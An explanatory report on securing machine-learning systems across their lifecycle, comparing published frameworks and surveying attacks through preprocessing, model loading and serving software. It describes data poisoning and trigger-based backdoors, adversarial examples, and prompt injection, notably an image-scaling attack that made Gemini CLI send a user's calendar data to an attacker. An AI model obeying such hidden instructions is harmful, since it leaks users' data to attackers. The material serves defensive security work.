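# Security engineering for machine learning: the development lifecycle, system integration, compilers and lifetime support

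## What is security engineering, and what does machine learning change?

Security engineering is the practice of building systems that keep working when someone tries to make them fail. Banks and armed forces drove much of its early development, and it draws on cryptography, access control, testing, economics and psychology. It differs from the rest of engineering because it has to deal with an opponent. For example, a fault that disrupts one payment in ten million is minor when it occurs at random, but a thief who learns how to trigger it can do so as often as they like.

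Security engineering begins with a threat model, a statement of what needs protection, from whom, and what the attacker can see and do. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes a typical procedure. Engineers list the system's assets, which Microsoft now considers to include machine learning models and training data. They diagram the system's parts and the data that flow between them. Then they try to think like a capable attacker and question their own assumptions, for instance that the open-source code they rely on is not malicious.

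Designers also mark the trust boundaries on such a drawing. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a source the designers do not trust to a component they trust. There is one between the public internet and a company's private network, and there may be another between two programs on the same machine. Data that crosses a trust boundary needs checking, and sometimes the right decision is to let none across.

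A security development lifecycle is a set of security tasks for every stage of a product's life, from requirements to retirement. The best-known one is Microsoft's.

### Microsoft's lifecycle and what it replaced

The older approach was called "penetrate and patch": someone breaks in, the maker repairs that hole, and everyone waits for the next break-in. Lipner, in *The Security Development Lifecycle*, a talk he gave as Microsoft's director of security engineering strategy, dates it to the 1960s. Microsoft was still working this way four decades later. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), an analyst at the research firm IDC complains that the company had kept patching the affected program without changing the architecture that exposed it.

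Two worms, Code Red and Nimda, pushed Microsoft to make security a priority in 2001. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the engineer Michael Howard recalls that the worms led some customers to reconsider using the company's web server. He also recalls that his small team had been helping product groups one at a time, which worked but did not scale. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates emailed all staff to announce "Trustworthy Computing". In the email, reproduced in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), he told staff to choose security when it conflicted with new features, and to do so at every stage of development.

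Microsoft then ran a series of "security pushes", in which whole product teams stopped to take training, model threats, and review and test code. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) concede that the pushes crammed work that belonged in several phases of a project into a short period. The Security Development Lifecycle spread that work across the phases again. Microsoft launched it in July 2004, according to Lipner in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, and made it mandatory for software that handles personal data, serves organisations or connects to a network.

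At the requirements stage, a central security group gives the product team an adviser. During design, the team writes a threat model for each component. While coding, it runs tools that scan the source for known kinds of mistake, and it fuzzes the program, feeding it malformed inputs to see whether it breaks. Once the software is functionally complete, the team carries out a security push. Before release, the central group, which did not write the code, does a final review. After release, the team must answer reports of new flaws and trace their causes. Lipner and Howard report a consensus among Microsoft's security staff that threat modelling matters most. They give penetration testing (hiring people to break in) a smaller role, as a check on readiness. If the testers find many flaws, an earlier stage has failed and the team should return to it.

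Windows Server 2003, the first Microsoft operating system built with most of these steps, had fewer serious security bulletins in its first year than Windows 2000 had. Its web server had one in two years. Lipner later cited fuzzing by the researcher Dan Kaminsky that found 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 and 7 potentially exploitable ones in Office 2010. Microsoft chose to publish these before-and-after comparisons, and compilers and operating systems gained their own defences in the same years, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the lifecycle. In 2005, Lipner and Howard thought it was too early for conclusive claims. The lifecycle plausibly helped, though, and other firms adopted similar practices. Microsoft had added material on machine learning by 2022 and extended the lifecycle further in 2026.

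### From data to retirement

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, together with the arithmetic that turns an input into an answer. The weights are set by a training program rather than by hand. The program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Turning raw examples into a working product takes several more stages, and an attacker has something to gain at each of them.

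As a hypothetical example, a small company wants to make a phone app that classifies photographs of skin lesions. The user photographs a mole, and the app reports either that it looks harmless or that a doctor should see it. The company downloads an image model that someone else trained and published, trains it further on lesion photographs labelled by dermatologists, compiles it for the phone's chip and releases the app. It expects people to use the app for years. The threat model would identify possible attackers, such as an extortionist, a competitor or someone who wants a "looks harmless" result to show an insurer.

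**Data.** Anyone who can add photographs to the collection or change the labels can poison it, which means corrupting the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker may want the model to perform badly in general or to get a few chosen cases wrong. A subtler aim is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a square of white pixels as an example. In the lesion app, the trigger could be a small blue sticker beside the mole that turns every answer to "harmless". The attacker may need to poison only a small share of the data to induce failures, about 0.001 per cent, or one item in a hundred thousand, according to a slide by Vassilev on generative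 systems.

**Training.** An attacker can target the training code, the libraries it uses, the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training programs normally shuffle the examples. In *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, a talk on his group's research, Anderson describes how an attacker who controls the shuffle can bias a model even when every example and label is correct. In his example, a credit-scoring model is trained first on ten rich men and ten poor women, and later examples do not fully remove the resulting bias.

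The lesion app is more obviously exposed, because its maker starts from a stranger's model. In *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, McGraw, Bonett and colleagues (2019) found few examples of attacks on the model itself in the literature, but they could imagine someone publishing a model with latent behaviour that others would adopt without knowing. By 2025, Vassilev and colleagues listed this as an established kind of supply-chain attack.

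To evaluate the model, developers hold back some of the labelled photographs from training and measure how often the model classifies them correctly. An attacker who can edit those photographs, or the recorded scores, can get a bad model approved. An attacker who has planted a backdoor triggered by a blue sticker doesn't need to tamper with the test, because none of the test photographs contain blue stickers.

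**Conversion and compilation.** The trained model has to be turned into something a phone can run. A converter rewrites it in another format, often storing its numbers with fewer bits to make it smaller and faster (quantisation), and a machine learning compiler turns it into optimised code for the chip. The company ships this compiled version, so tests done only before this step don't cover it. Anyone who controls the converter or compiler, or the computer they run on, can also alter the model after those tests.

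**Serving software** loads a model, passes inputs to it and returns its outputs. Most of the research literature concerns attacks at this stage, especially adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that a vision model misclassified as speed limit signs. Inputs can also make a model use far more time and energy than usual, as Anderson's group found. The group reports that a few Chinese characters in a Russian text could stall a translation system. Other attackers send a model many queries to copy it or to recover details of its training data.

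Prompt injection is a weakness specific to models that process language, in which the model follows text in the data it reads as if that text were an instruction. This works because the application joins its own instructions and outside material into a single input. The lesion classifier is immune because it takes only pictures. If the company later added a language model to summarise letters from the user's clinic, a sentence hidden in a letter could change what the summary says.

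To monitor the product after release, the company collects error reports and perhaps photographs with corrections from users. An attacker can submit false reports and corrections or flood the company with them. If the company uses the corrections in the next round of training, every user can supply training data. McGraw and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a system harmed in this way, because internet trolls fed it material that made its output bigoted.

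**Retirement.** When the company stops maintaining the app, copies stay on people's phones. An attacker can keep exploiting any weakness found later, because the company won't fix it. An attacker might also take over an abandoned address from which the app still fetches updates. The model's old weights may also reveal information about the patients whose photographs were used to train it.

### Four differences from ordinary software

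Most of the tampering described so far has a counterpart in ordinary software, where attackers corrupt libraries, build tools and update channels. Machine learning changes what the defender can do about it in four ways.

The model has no full specification to test against, though ordinary software seldom has one either. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells the case of a computer-controlled chemical reactor with a rule that all controlled variables should stay as they were after a fault. The engineers who wrote the rule meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean the valve settings, so their program held a catalyst valve open until the reactor overheated. Still, somebody could have written the rule properly, and a tester could then have checked the program against it. For the lesion classifier, no one can write down which arrangements of pixels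 are melanoma, which is why the company used a model instead of programming a rule. The dermatologists' labels stand in for a specification, but they cover only the photographs the dermatologists saw.

Even in ordinary software, data shapes behaviour as code does. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that brought down 8.5 million Windows machines. Shaw puts the damage at over $5 billion. CrowdStrike had validated its last code release in February and regarded the new file as only data. Machine learning depends on data much more, since two models with identical code and different training photographs are different programs. Microsoft's original lifecycle relies heavily on code review, but even a perfect review can miss a poisoned model.

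When someone reports that a program writes past the end of its memory, a programmer can usually find the lines responsible, correct them and run the tests again. But a model's wrong answer about one mole comes from a great many weights, nearly all of which also contribute to right answers. According to McGraw and colleagues, irrelevant variation in the input, such as faint noise, becomes entangled with the useful signal in what the model learns. This is why a little well-chosen noise can make a model label a turtle as a rifle. The usual repair is more training, which may disturb answers that were right before. Decisions that depend on so many weights are also hard to defend. Anderson warned in 2008 that a firm using neural networks to detect intruders would be unable to explain to a court the rules behind its decisions.

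Finally, developers can describe a model's behaviour only statistically. Shaw borrows the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's phrase "probably approximately correct" for such results. The lesion company might find that its model was right about 94 per cent of its test photographs, and could then expect a similar figure for new photographs of the same sort. McGraw and colleagues point out that such a test guarantees nothing about other sorts of input, which an attacker is free to choose.

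Suppose a backdoored model answers exactly as a sound one does unless the trigger is present, and that the trigger occurs by chance in a fraction *p* of ordinary photographs. The accuracy of the two models on ordinary photographs can then differ by at most *p*. If *p* is one in a million, a test with 10,000 such photographs has about a one per cent chance of including at least one trigger. An attacker, however, can activate the backdoor every time by adding the trigger, a blue sticker.

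Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable information-theoretic proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, and that some theoretical results show limits on what popular defences can achieve. Developers mostly adopt a defence because it has stopped the attacks tried so far, and a new attack may get past it while an app that relies on it is still on people's phones.

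## What would a security development lifecycle for machine learning contain?

A company can decide beforehand how much error it will accept and keep records good enough to trace a fault, though no lifecycle can rule out a new attack on a model. Several groups have published frameworks for doing this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its advice in *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extends an existing list of practices for ordinary software. It is aimed at large general-purpose models, but most of its tasks also suit a small classifier. The standards body ETSI published a formal European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models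 and Systems* (2025).

Microsoft announced in February 2026 that it was expanding its security development lifecycle to cover AI. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from a group based at Canadian universities, instead starts from machine learning operations (MLOps), the practice of automating how a company trains, releases and updates its models. It adds security tasks to each step.

### The tasks, stage by stage

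Each task should leave evidence so that someone who wasn't there can check the work later. Booth and colleagues want firms to set up their tools to record this evidence automatically, for instance where a training set came from and whether anyone has altered it.

The lifecycle starts with requirements, which the company sets before anyone collects photographs. The NCSC advises developers to consider at this stage how a model failure would affect the wider product and how much risk they are willing to accept. In the lesion app, the worst failure is calling a melanoma harmless. The company can limit that error to, say, 5 in every 100 melanomas on ordinary photographs and 10 in 100 on photographs that somebody has altered. ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk from functions a product doesn't need, such as a model's ability to accept several kinds of input when the product uses only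 one. The company should therefore choose a model that accepts only images. The evidence from this stage is a dated document that gives each limit, the reason for it and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk.

For threat modelling, Zhang and colleagues use STRIDE, a method in which a team checks every part of the system diagram for six threats: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody logged), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). Their example is a pedestrian detector for cars. Its diagram has 16 parts, which makes 96 combinations of part and threat, and they rated 6 of these as highly likely. Five of the 6 concern the source of the camera images or the channel that brings them in. McGraw and his colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning offer an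 architectural risk analysis that lists what can go wrong in each component of a generic machine learning system. It sets no tasks, so a team would use it here to help think of threats.

The NCSC also asks what the attacker can learn. If the lesion company names the public model it started from, an attacker can download the same model, develop an attack on it and try it on the app. Secrecy helps less than it would for an online service, because the company gives every user a copy of the weights. For the same reason, it can't follow the recommendation by Booth and colleagues to permit only indirect access to weights. The team should record that as an accepted risk. The finished threat model is the diagram and a list of threats, each with a decision, an owner and a test. ETSI requires developers to revisit it when they change a setting, and to tell the organisations that run the system about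 any threat they can't resolve.

The lifecycle should include a record of every item of training data. Microsoft argues that training data deserves the same protection as source code. In its example, an attacker poisons a login system so that a picture of a raccoon with a monocle works as a skeleton key. ETSI wants developers to note the source and date of any public data they collect, because they will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. The record lets them check whether their dataset includes a batch that has been reported as bad.

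The NCSC suggests that several people label each item, that someone audits a random sample of labels bought from outside, and that no single labeller handles a large part of the set. Academics have done most of the testing of techniques that search a finished dataset for poisoned items, and the NCSC recommends these techniques only as a last resort. In the lesion app, two dermatologists would label each photograph separately and a third would settle disagreements. The company would record each photograph's clinic, date, labellers and hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. If a clinic turned out to have sent doctored photographs, the company could remove them and identify which versions of the model were trained on them.

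The computers used for training are a prime target, according to the NCSC, because they bring a company's valuable data together with outside software and models. ETSI requires a dedicated environment for this work, open only to people who need it, and forbids keeping private training data anywhere else. The lesion company also has to vet the stranger's model it starts from. Booth and colleagues recommend verifying where such a model came from, scanning it and testing it thoroughly. These steps would expose a swapped file or a model that performed worse than advertised, but could easily miss a backdoor.

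The training record should list the versions of the code and data, the hash of the starting weights, the settings and the order of the examples, since Anderson's group found that the order alone can bias a model. Zhang and colleagues propose that the company sign this record cryptographically and that two people, a data scientist and a security engineer, approve each new version. The record will still have gaps. Booth and colleagues point out that developers can track source code completely, but nobody can trace everything that went into the final weights, which exist only after training. They ask firms to document the parts that their secure practices don't cover.

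Evaluation tests the model against the limits in the requirements. ETSI recommends independent testers who know the kind of system being tested. For the lesion app, they would use photographs that the training team has never had access to, and then the same photographs with changed lighting, added noise and objects such as stickers. The photographs must also include enough melanomas. A model that misses 5 per cent of melanomas would still have a probability of 0.95^*n* of catching all *n* in a test by luck. For 40 melanomas that is about 13 per cent, so a perfect score on 40 wouldn't show that the app meets its limit. The probability drops below 5 per cent at 59. The evidence is a report that lists every failure and gives the hash of the exact file tested. Booth and colleagues would have the team repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model or adds a data source.

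To check conversion and compilation, the company should run the same photographs through the model before and after these steps and compare the answers, which is called differential testing. For the lesion app, the company should do this on several of the phones that users own. The evidence would be the name, version and settings of the converter and compiler, the hashes of the input and output files, and a list of every photograph whose result changed. Booth and colleagues suggest recording compiler versions and saving models in a way that leaves little room for malicious content, since some file formats allow a saved model to carry code that runs when someone opens it.

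At release, a reviewer from outside the project checks that the earlier evidence exists and that it matches the file the company is about to ship. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of any model components they pass on, and a policy on how to report flaws. They must also give users guidance on the system's limits and how it is likely to fail. The lesion company would state which cameras and skin tones it had tested, and give a monitored address for reports. It would archive each release, as Booth and colleagues advise, so that it could investigate or restore an old version. The release should also include digital signatures and a bill of materials, which lists the product's components.

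Once the model is in use, somebody has to notice when it starts to fail, and the NCSC warns that the model can't be relied on to do this itself. This is difficult for the lesion app because the phone does the classifying, so the company never sees most of the photographs, and a user whose melanoma was classified as harmless may not find out for a year. The company would have to ask clinics for the eventual diagnoses of patients who had used the app. It could also watch for sudden changes in the share of "harmless" results on each type of phone, if users agree to send that figure. It should keep users' corrections out of the training data until someone has checked them.

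Booth and colleagues want firms to decide in advance when they would stop using a model or return to an earlier one, and to have a fallback to use in the meantime. For the lesion app, the fallback could be a screen that tells everyone to see a doctor. The evidence at this stage is the monitoring data, a log of incidents and the reason for each decision to act or wait.

Retirement is the stage with the fewest published tasks. ETSI requires a developer who decommissions a system to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The lesion company can delete the patients' photographs from its own computers and keep the hashes and a record of the deletion. It can switch off the copies of the app on people's phones only if it built in a way to do so before the first release, such as an expiry date after which the app stops classifying unless the company renews it. The company also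 has to keep control of the address from which the app fetches updates, and should record who is responsible for it.

### How the published frameworks compare

| Stage | NCSC | Booth and colleagues | ETSI | Microsoft | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and threat modelling | Known attacks on machine learning, level of acceptable risk | Risk modelling, high priority | Required, with regular reviews recommended | One of six technical areas | STRIDE analysis |
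| Data | Trusted sources, checks on labels | Search for poisoning, record of origin | Record of source and date | Same protection as source code | Validation against a clean reference set |
| Training | Secure development environment | Separate, monitored environments | Dedicated environment | Same protection for weights as for source code | Restricted access, adversarial training |
| Evaluation | Automated attack tests, red teaming | Tests, repeated after retraining | Security assessment before release | Trials of defences in real workloads | Minimum scores under attack |
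| Conversion and compilers | Trusted sources for build and deployment software | **Compilers named**, low priority | Compilers not named | Compilers not named | Model export listed, compilers not named |
| System integration | **Yes:** effects of model failure on the wider system | **Yes:** within scope | **Yes:** minimum permissions on other systems | **Yes:** identity and permissions of agents | **Yes:** authentication and limits on access |
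| Release | Limits on access to the model | Hashes or signatures, archive | Hashes, guidance for users | Model publishing | Staged deployment |
| Operation | Logs of queries, tests of models that keep learning | Response to flaws; deployment and operation out of scope | Monitoring, security updates "where possible" | Observability, shutdown mechanisms | Monitoring, rollback, incident response |
| Support until retirement | Decommissioning, lessons learned | Criteria for ending use, no retirement stage | Secure disposal, no support period | Not named | Updates, no retirement stage |

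Compilers are covered least well. Booth and colleagues rate only 5 of 48 tasks as low priority, and 2 of those 5 are the tasks on compilers and build tools. Both come from NIST's list for ordinary software and concern compiler features that make a program harder to attack. Neither includes checking that a compiled model gives the same answers as the original. A firm could do that under a separate practice, on testing executable code, if it took "executable code" to include the compiled model. ETSI requires developers to test every model, application and system they release, which would include the compiled app, but it doesn't require them to compare the compiled model with the original either.

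All the frameworks deal with the software around the model. The NCSC concentrates on limiting the damage a model's mistakes can do, and suggests surrounding the model with fixed rules. ETSI requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. Microsoft goes into more detail because it is mainly concerned with language models connected to tools, stored memories and one another.

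Microsoft's framework has six pillars and six technical areas. The pillars are research, policy, standards, enablement (tools and training for staff), collaboration between disciplines, and continuous improvement. They describe how a large company organises the work and would mean little to a firm with four employees. The technical areas are closer to tasks: threat modelling, observability, protection of what a system remembers, identity and permissions for agents (programs in which a model takes actions), model publishing, and shutdown. The areas covering memory and agents don't apply to the lesion app, but the other four do. In the announcement, Microsoft gives each area a single line and promises practical guidance in the following months.

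ETSI's standard comes closest to covering a product's whole life. Its 13 principles cover five phases, from design to end of life, and ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the entire AI life cycle. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. However, it requires developers to provide security updates only "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they can't. It sets no minimum number of years for support, so the length depends on contracts and the law.

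### A test on pedestrian detection

Zhang and colleagues tried their framework on an existing research model that finds pedestrians in street photographs. The training set had 2,975 images from German cities, and the test set had 500. They measured the miss rate, roughly the share of pedestrians the model misses, averaged over nine false-alarm rates ranging from one per hundred images to one per image.

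They attacked the model in three ways. To poison the training data, they moved about 10 per cent of the pedestrian labels onto other objects, such as trees and streetlights. The other attacks altered images after training. The fast gradient sign method works out, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the model's error, and then shifts every pixel slightly in the harmful direction:

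x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the image, L is the model's error, ∇L measures how the error changes with each pixel, and ε is the size of the shift, which was 0.03 in the main test. DeepFool, the third attack, searches in several steps for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

The defence combined four training techniques. One mixes patches from different images to dilute poisoned examples, and another stops training once the model no longer improves on held-back images. The third, adversarial training, adds attacked images with correct labels to the training set. The fourth, distillation, trains one model on another's outputs.

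The defended model did much better under attack. Poisoning raised the undefended model's miss rate from 9.9 to 21.7 per cent, while the defended model missed 12.8 per cent. Under the fast gradient sign method, the undefended model missed 35.6 per cent and the defended model 14.9 per cent. When the team combined that method with DeepFool, the miss rates were 61.4 per cent for the undefended model and 22.8 per cent for the defended one.

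However, when there was no attack, the defences raised the miss rate from 9.9 to 11.4 per cent, or 15 more missed pedestrians in every thousand. They also increased the time to process an image on a data-centre chip from 39 to 47 milliseconds. Security monitoring used another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12 to 15 per cent more processor time. Few phones could spare that much for a skin app, and Zhang and colleagues accept that small devices may need a lighter version.

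The loss of accuracy also depends heavily on tuning. In a second experiment with a different stopping rule, the undefended model missed 11.3 per cent. Adversarial training at the strength used in the main test raised this to 16.35 per cent, and doubling the strength raised it to 23.65 per cent. Training at the strongest setting also took 450 passes through the data, compared with 290 with no defence.

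The experiment tested a set of defences but not most of the lifecycle. It did not measure whether threat modelling, records of origin or incident plans prevented anything. Adversarial training combined with early stopping sometimes matched or outperformed the full set of defences, so much of the benefit may come from techniques a team could adopt without any framework. The experiment also used standard attacks, whereas a real attacker who knew about the defences would design an attack to get around them.

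Zhang and colleagues assign the work to eight roles, from a business stakeholder to a dedicated security engineer, but give no figure for the staff time. They concede that a small team may find the roles overwhelming and have to merge some, which weakens the rule that different people should check each other's work. To test the lifecycle, someone would have to compare teams that followed it with similar teams that didn't, and count the flaws found afterwards.

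### A lifecycle of its own, or an extension?

Zhang and colleagues argue that machine learning systems have fundamentally different vulnerabilities from traditional software, so they build their lifecycle around the training pipeline. Microsoft takes a similar view of the problem but expands its existing lifecycle instead. It says that AI blurs the trust boundaries its original lifecycle depends on, because a model takes in commands and untrusted material together. It also says that updates to models and tools now arrive faster than traditional reviews can handle them.

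The best reason for a separate lifecycle is that a model can behave differently or get worse without any change to its code. In ordinary development, a review usually starts when a programmer changes the code. The lesion app's model might be retrained every month on new photographs and behave differently each time. Even a model that nobody touches can get worse, for instance when a new phone's camera renders skin in a redder tone. A team that reviews only code changes will miss both problems.

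Most of the work is the same as for other software. Of the 48 tasks that Booth and colleagues list, 42 come from NIST's framework for ordinary software, a few with altered wording, and for 10 of the 42 they add nothing about AI. The 6 new tasks deal almost entirely with protecting and checking data and weights. The NCSC also wants developers to use its principles alongside normal security practice.

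Two lifecycles would also leave a gap between them, which an attacker would look for. If the lesion company's data scientists follow one process until they have a trained model, and its app developers follow another once they receive a file, the converter and the compiler fall between the two processes. Each team could reasonably assume that the other had checked them.

An extension seems the better choice, provided that the company broadens what counts as a change. New training data, a new starting model, a new compiler version or a new type of phone should each trigger a review, just as a change to the code does. ETSI already recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model, with fresh security tests, and Booth and colleagues ask for new tests after retraining. Neither covers the case where the world changes and the company does nothing, so the team also needs a fixed date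 for reviewing the model.

### The checklist objection

Critics of security frameworks complain that people end up filling in forms. A team can tick "threat model complete" after a half-hour meeting. Microsoft, the NCSC, and Booth and colleagues all say their frameworks are not checklists. Microsoft says that a policy fails against real threats when people tick off its requirements mechanically, so it writes the requirements with engineers and gives the engineers worked examples. Booth and colleagues tell firms to choose tasks according to risk, cost and feasibility, and to drop those that don't apply.

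Because the framework lets a firm drop any task it judges unsuitable, a hospital that wants to buy the lesion app can't tell much from the firm's claim to follow it. ETSI instead words many of its provisions as obligations, and a companion document explains how to assess whether a system meets them. A buyer can check compliance, but a supplier can do the minimum that satisfies each provision.

Numerical thresholds are harder to manipulate than a ticked box, but a badly chosen one can still mislead. Zhang and colleagues' policy for the pedestrian detector requires a model to keep at least 80 per cent of its normal performance under specified attacks. They warn that settings chosen for pedestrians may be wrong elsewhere. Suppose the same threshold were applied to the lesion app, and its model normally caught 95 of every 100 melanomas but only 76 under attack. The model would pass because it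 kept exactly 80 per cent of its normal performance, even though the number of melanomas it missed would rise from 5 to 24.

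## How do attacks enter through the software around a model?

The 80 per cent threshold applies only to the model. In the lesion app, a photograph passes through several other programs before the user reads an answer. The phone's software decodes the image file, and the app shrinks the picture to the size the model accepts. The serving software, which has already loaded the model from a file, runs it on the picture. More code turns the resulting numbers into a message on the screen. In a product built around a language model, that last step may also send an email or fetch a web page. An attacker can attack any of these programs, and in 2025 researchers reported serious flaws at four points in this process.

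### Preprocessing

Preprocessing prepares an input for a model. Many image classifiers accept only one size of picture, often a few hundred pixels across, while a phone's camera produces pictures several thousand pixels across. The simplest way to shrink a picture is to keep some of its pixels and discard the rest. If each side becomes *s* times shorter, this method keeps one pixel in *s*². For example, shrinking a picture from 4,000 pixels across to 200 (*s* = 20) keeps one pixel in 400.

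An attacker who knows which pixels scaling keeps can change only those. A person viewing the full picture would notice faint speckles at most, but the model receives a picture made entirely of the attacker's pixels. Better scaling methods blend neighbouring pixels, but some still give a few pixels much more weight than the others, and an attacker can target those.

Xiao and colleagues described this image-scaling attack in 2019, and in 2020 Quiring and colleagues traced its cause to how scaling programs sample pixels. As Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues point out in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), the model in Xiao's attack correctly labels the picture it receives. The scaling program has already turned the original into a different picture. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because it would label the substitute more reliably.

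The attack became more serious once products passed images to language models, because the hidden picture can contain written instructions. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) demonstrated this on Gemini CLI, a command-line tool from Google. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that lets one program operate others, including Google Calendar. A user uploaded an image that looked harmless. When the software shrank the image, text appeared in it, and the model followed the text and used Zapier to send the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. Nobody had to approve this, because the connection's default settings approved every action automatically.

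The attack also worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and several other products. Google's Vertex AI Studio kept showing the full-size image, so even a careful user could not spot the text. Trail of Bits reports only its own demonstrations and no criminal use.

The scaling step produced the hidden text, and the automatic approval allowed it to cause a leak. Improving only the model's ability to read pictures would have made the attack more reliable. The attack would have failed if the model always ignored instructions in pictures, but developers can't yet guarantee that behaviour.

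Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or, if they do shrink them, to show users the exact picture the model receives. The lesion company has to shrink photographs because its model accepts only one size, but it could display the reduced version beside the result. Trail of Bits suspects that phones are more exposed than other devices because their software more often enforces a fixed size and offers weaker scaling methods. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025) extended the idea to audio conversion and other kinds of preprocessing.

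### Loading a model file

The lesion company started by downloading a stranger's model as a file. Many model files use pickle, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file contains a list of steps for rebuilding the saved data, and a step can call a function. Whoever wrote the file chooses the function, which may have nothing to do with the model. Opening the file can therefore run an attacker's code with all the permissions of the person who opened it.

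In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, according to Smith and Ingram's *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). Others were still turning up a year later, despite several countermeasures. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, partly blame developers who care more about a model's performance than its security.

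Hugging Face developed the safetensors format, which removes the list of steps. A safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to carry out, so a file can run code only if the loading program contains a bug.

Safetensors does not protect against backdoored weights, which load just like sound ones. The file also does not include the code that runs the model, so users have to get it elsewhere. Some publishers supply their own code with the weights, which brings back the risk of running malicious code.

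PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, kept pickle files but added a restricted loading mode meant to accept weights and refuse anything dangerous. Its documentation described this mode as safe. In April 2025 a public advisory credited Ji'an Zhou with finding that a malicious file could run code even in this mode. According to the advisory, which Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces, developers were using the restricted mode because they knew the ordinary one was unsafe. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected versions 2.5.1 and earlier, and PyTorch's developers fixed it in version 2.6.0.

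The developers of Keras, another such library, introduced a safe mode for a similar weakness after version 2.12. According to Smith and Ingram, however, Keras still runs the old, vulnerable code for files from earlier versions so that people can keep using their old models. An attacker can therefore bypass the safe mode by supplying a file in the old format.

In all these cases the weakness is in the loading program, so the quality of the model makes no difference. The attacker's code runs before the model classifies anything, and the file need not contain a working model. If the lesion company opened such a file on its training computer, the code could copy the patients' photographs.

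### Serving software

Suppose the lesion company adds the feature that summarises letters from the user's clinic, but the language model it needs is too large for a phone. The company would then have to run the model on a server and accept requests over the network. It would probably use existing software for this, such as NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, an open-source program that can run models from many libraries.

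In *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, the security company Wiz describes how its researchers combined several flaws in Triton. An error message from the component that runs Python models disclosed a private internal name. Another feature, which speeds up data transfer, didn't check whether the memory a client asked to use belonged to that client. Each flaw looked minor by itself, but Wiz rates the combination as critical. An outsider without a password could potentially have taken control of the server, then stolen the model, read the letters or altered the summaries.

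Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a fix 81 days later, on 4 August. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), a public record of one of the flaws, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that found no sign of exploitation. CISA made the assessment on 6 August, only two days after the fix came out, so it is weak evidence about servers whose owners were slow to install the update.

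A second set of flaws spread because programmers copied code. In 2024, researchers at another security company, Oligo Security, examined Meta's Llama Stack, a set of programs for running Meta's language models (*ShadowMQ*). Llama Stack accepted pickle data over a network connection without checking who had sent it, so anyone who could reach that connection could run code on the server by sending a message.

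Oligo then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve and Modular's Max Server, all of which run models for other people's products. Some developers had adapted whole files from other projects, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment that credits vLLM. This kind of copying is hard to track because a bill of materials that lists vLLM and SGLang as separate components would not show that SGLang contains a file adapted from vLLM.

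In October 2024, Meta replaced pickle with a format that holds only data, and Modular made a similar change in June 2025. NVIDIA added a check that the sender holds a secret key, and vLLM's developers made a newer, safe engine the default. Oligo considered SGLang's fixes incomplete and said that Sarathi-Serve, a research project, remained vulnerable.

The severity of such a flaw depends heavily on who can reach the connection. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two severity scores for Meta's version, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Oligo found thousands of connections open to the internet that used ZeroMQ, the messaging library involved. But ZeroMQ has many other uses, and Oligo says only that some of the connections clearly belonged to AI servers in use. These findings don't show how many servers were vulnerable. Oligo sells a product that detects such flaws, so it has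 a reason to stress the danger, but the projects' own repairs confirm that the flaws were real.

Replacing the model would have protected none of these servers. A better model would only have made the server more worth breaking into.

### Output

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their emails and documents by searching for relevant material and adding it to the language model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send them an email, so outsiders can place text where the search may find it.

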